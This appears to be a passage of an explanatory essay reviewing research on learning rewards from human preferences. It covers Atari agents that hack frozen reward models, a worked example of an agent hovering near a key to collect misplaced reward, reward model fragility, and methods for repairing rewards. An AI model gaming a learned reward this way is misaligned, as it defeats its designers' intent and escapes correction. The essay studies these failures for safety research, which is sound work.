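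Regret explains why a labeller would value a hit in Pong that hasn't yet scored, but not why the agent dropped balls. Under regret, a good hit only avoids a loss and a deliberate drop is an error, so labels that matched regret exactly would never have made dropping worthwhile. The contractors seem to have credited hits for the chances they created without penalizing drops heavily enough.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model that fits this case better. It assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward in it plus their own estimate of what will follow. In chess, someone may prefer clips in which the agent captures the queen, but only because they expect the capture to lead to a win. An algorithm that treats those choices as based only on the reward within the clip learns to value the capture itself, much as the Atari agents learned to value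 hitting the ball. The proposed method learns separate functions for the reward and the labeller's expectations, so the agent can pursue the reward alone.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, this recovers the labeller's goal even when the expectations are wrong. The regret model doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose a labeller wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. The labeller will prefer clips in which the robot heads left. An algorithm that assumes the labeller understands the grid will infer that something on the left is valuable.

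Another option is to change how people label. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked nine people which path they preferred and another nine which had "better immediate outcomes". The second wording moved choices towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Training people to calculate summed reward had a clearer effect on their choices, but the reward functions learned from those choices led to comparatively poor play. The researchers' explanation is that such labels don't always determine which behavior is best.

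In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what a clip shows, which was already close to the "immediate outcomes" wording. The contractors still gave credit for exploration that had not yet produced results.

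## What happened when the reward model was frozen?

In the runs described so far, the labeller kept comparing new clips while the agent learned. Christiano and colleagues had already tested training without these later labels in 2017, using simulated labels and drawing all the clips from the beginning of training. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

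Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that an improving agent reaches situations that the early clips don't contain, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. The Pong scores make this plausible. Random play loses by an average of 20.4 points in a game to 21, so it wins about 0.6 points per game, and clips of it contain about 35 lost points for each point won. A reward model trained on these clips has plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but almost none that scoring is good. It therefore learns to penalize only misses, which an agent can avoid by volleying endlessly.

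### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on the full label schedule, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million agent steps. This reward model had received labels throughout its original training run, not just on early clips.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step and the original agent had learned from rewards that kept changing. Ibarz and colleagues infer that training the policy and the reward model together isn't a problem in itself.

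In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. During training, the model's predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. This is reward hacking, because the agent gained high reward through behavior that the designers didn't want. Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the agents but did not describe the behavior in the paper.

A lack of demonstrations probably doesn't explain why the scores collapsed, although these three games depend most on demonstrations and the paper says only that the new agents started from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations had made no progress at all, so new agents without them would have had no score to lose. Missing demonstrations also wouldn't explain why the predicted reward went up.

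The failures are more surprising because the reward models trained on simulated labels for Hero and Montezuma's Revenge had looked sound when the researchers plotted learned reward against true reward. Those plots used the play of the agent that had trained alongside the reward model. A reward model can match the true reward well on that play and still give high reward to behavior that agent never produced.

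### How an agent exploits a reward model

Preference labels compare whole clips, so they give little information about which step within a clip deserves the reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned and true reward agreed less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. They suggest that this makes a reward model exploitable in games where an agent can benefit from badly timed rewards.

Suppose, for example, that picking up a key earns one point. The true reward is 1 at pickup and 0 at every other step, but the reward model spreads the point over the 25 steps of approaching the key, giving 0.04 at each. For a clip that shows the whole approach, both versions add up to 1. If the labeller compares this clip with one in which nothing happens, both give a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, that the labeller prefers the approach, so the loss is the same. Clips that stop just short of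 the key would increase the loss for the spread-out version. But the frames look much alike, and the reward model has only a few thousand labels to learn the exact timing from.

The error is harmless if the agent walks straight to the key and takes it, but an agent that hovers near the key for 1,000 steps gets 40 predicted points and no true ones. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive to hover. With γ = 0.99, hovering forever is worth 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4, while approaching the key and taking it is worth about 0.89 if no other reward follows, so the best policy under this reward model never picks up the key.

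If labelling continues, the labeller can correct the exploit, because an agent that hovers most of the time produces clips full of hovering. The reward model gives such a clip 25 × 0.04 = 1 point, the same as a clip in which the agent takes the key, so it predicts that the labeller is equally likely to choose either. The labeller chooses the key. The labeller then compares hovering with a clip in which nothing happens and calls a tie, although the model had predicted a 73% chance that hovering would win. Both corrections lower the reward for hovering relative to taking the key. They also change the rewards for the old experience in the agent's replay buffer. If the reward model is frozen, nobody makes these comparisons and the agent keeps hovering.

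*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes another possible route. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network's output badly wrong. A game-playing agent can't edit the pixels directly, but it might find a way of playing that produces screens with the same effect.

### Do new labels prevent reward hacking?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. They conclude that keeping a person in the training loop is effective at preventing it in Atari games. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the frozen runs differed from the online runs in having a new agent as well as no new labels. A new agent may find an exploit that the original agent would have missed even without further labels. The researchers could have separated these explanations by training the original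 agent for longer on the frozen reward model, or by training a new agent while labelling continued, but they report neither test.

The published curves also show only one run per game. The researchers picked each reward model because its agent had scored well, but a high score may reflect luck as much as a good reward model. They report no comparable collapse in the other six games, so 50 million steps on a frozen reward model don't always lead to reward hacking.

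Online training did not stop exploitation from starting either. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. The scores then recovered, which is good evidence that labels can correct reward hacking after it has begun. It is perhaps better evidence than the frozen runs, because the same agent found an exploit and then gave it up.

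How quickly they do so depends on how often clips are labelled. Late in the full schedule, the labeller compares about five pairs of clips for every 100,000 agent steps. An exploit that takes up half of the agent's play would appear in about five of those ten clips. One that takes up 1% would appear in about one labelled clip every million steps. People labelled new clips only about every 1.2 million steps, so an agent could exploit the reward model for the equivalent of 22 hours of play before anyone labelled a clip of it.

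Labelling also can't correct errors that the labeller doesn't notice. The frozen reward models came from the best of several runs, so they must have learned from simulated labels, because people labelled only one run per schedule. A simulated labeller reads the score and always recognizes that hovering earns nothing. A person who watches 1.7 seconds of hovering may think that the agent is about to take the key and give it credit for progress. The contractors' labels in Pong and Breakout had a similar effect. Although labelling continued throughout, the agent could still sometimes benefit from dropping the ball.

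Leike and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Atari experiments, recommend online feedback but point out that it responds only to outcomes that have already occurred. This is harmless in a game, because the agent can start again, but a physical robot could break its own hardware or injure someone before anyone labels the clip. Preventing that would require a reward model that is accurate in situations the agent has never visited. They suggest asking people about hypothetical situations, shown in generated videos or described in words. Whether better reward models can overcome such exploits in practice is an open question, which they call possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

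### Can a reward model train another agent?

Even when online labels keep the original agent learning the intended behavior, the finished reward model may be of little use for training another agent. McKinney et al. (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded mainly for running forward. They gave each reward model 2,000 simulated labels and varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, froze the ten resulting reward models, and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 new agents per length.

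Longer training made the original agents better and the new agents worse. In an example from the longest runs, nearly all the labelled clips showed high-scoring behavior, while the clips from a short run covered a wide range. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good running gives poor guidance to a new agent, which needs rewards that distinguish better clumsy movements from worse ones. In a small grid world, longer training did not make new agents worse.

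This explanation fits the Atari results less well. McKinney and colleagues collected labels at a constant rate, whereas about a third of the labels in the full Atari schedule came from the initial batch and the first tenth of the main loop. The Atari agents had also begun to score before they failed. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two failures are the same phenomenon.

Their second experiment looks more like the exploitation of a frozen reward model. It used a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow gap, with reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the labels contained little information about the outer room, and the reward model's estimates there were close to arbitrary. Some were higher than any estimate for the inner room, which could draw a new agent to the outer room. With a single reward model, some new agents did substantially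 better than the originals, but almost as many did substantially worse and received almost no reward.

When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging helps because separately trained networks make different errors where they have no data. If the errors were independent, averaging five would shrink their typical size by a factor of √5, to about 45%, so an arbitrary estimate would be less likely to exceed the reward for staying inside. The original agents did about equally well with one reward model or five, so the benefit of averaging did not show in their scores.

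Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, whereas Christiano and colleagues averaged three in their Atari work. The grid experiment suggests that using only one could have made the frozen reward models easier to exploit, but Ibarz and colleagues report no frozen runs with an ensemble.

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward model can't train a new agent, the method that produced it hasn't learned a reward function. They consider the method at most a way to learn a policy, with the reward model as a training aid. The distinction hardly matters to someone who needs only the trained agent, but it does to anyone who hopes to reuse the reward model with a better learning algorithm or a different kind of agent.

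In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by mathematical proof. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If each policy fixes which rooms the robot cleans, this reward never reverses the true order of two policies, although it sometimes scores them equally when one is better. If policies can also involve chance, the order can be reversed. A policy that cleans only the attic, with a probability of 0.6, earns 0.6 on both measures, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the robot's reward and 1 from the true reward, so the robot's reward ranks the worse policy higher.

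Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general for environments with finitely many states and actions. Across all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions are safe from reversals only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A learned reward will almost never meet that standard. They therefore recommend treating reward learning as a way to train a policy in a controlled setting, and testing the policy before deployment.

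Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is very strict. A single reversed pair makes a reward hackable, even if no agent would find it. By this definition the reward models for all nine Atari games were almost certainly hackable, yet agents collapsed in only three, so we can't use the theorem to predict which reward models will fail in practice. The theorem also applies to online training, because every successive version of the reward model is hackable. But online training limits the agent to 100,000 steps of optimizing any one version, and limiting optimization is one of the remedies that Skalse and colleagues propose.

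### Repairing and updating rewards

Later work has tried to make the corrections more efficient. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a reward function that a person has written and uses preference labels to fix it. In one simulation, the written reward is the average speed of traffic on a highway. The agent, which controls a fleet of self-driving cars, learns to block the on-ramp so that other vehicles can't merge.

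The method trains an agent on the current reward, and a simulated labeller compares the agent's behavior with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the written reward. If the written reward already ranked a pair correctly, training keeps the correction close to zero. If it ranked the pair wrongly, training favors lowering the reward of the worse behavior over raising the reward of the better one, so that the correction targets the exploit.

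In four environments, the method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a reward from scratch. Several alternatives fluctuated or got worse as they received more labels, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy. So collecting labels on the agent's latest behavior doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the test that McKinney and colleagues had called for. In three of the environments, they froze the repaired reward and used it to train new agents, who performed near-optimally in all three. They then trained the agents for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held up or improved in the traffic task and in a task of setting pandemic restrictions, but it eventually declined in a task of giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. They could see the decline only because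 they had the true reward to measure against. They advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and continually updated reward models for training a language model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma. In the fixed version, they collected all the preference labels on answers from the original model, trained a reward model, and then trained the language model on its rewards. In the updated version, they adjusted both models after every 64 labels. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied the labels in place of people. With fewer than 20,000 labels, an updated version that also chose the most informative pairs of answers matched the fixed version with 200,000.

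That is a large gain in efficiency, but it provides little evidence about reward hacking. Asghari and colleagues measured how often the simulated labeller preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. They did not track whether the learned reward rose as this win rate fell. For the fixed version, they kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts, so the result would not show a later collapse. The two versions also differed in how they selected answers and updated the language model.

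Training also collapsed when the reward model was continually updated. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods "tank" after a certain amount of training, though they don't attribute this to reward hacking. Their method reinforces each answer with a signal equal to the predicted probability that it beats an alternative, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse without any change to the labels.
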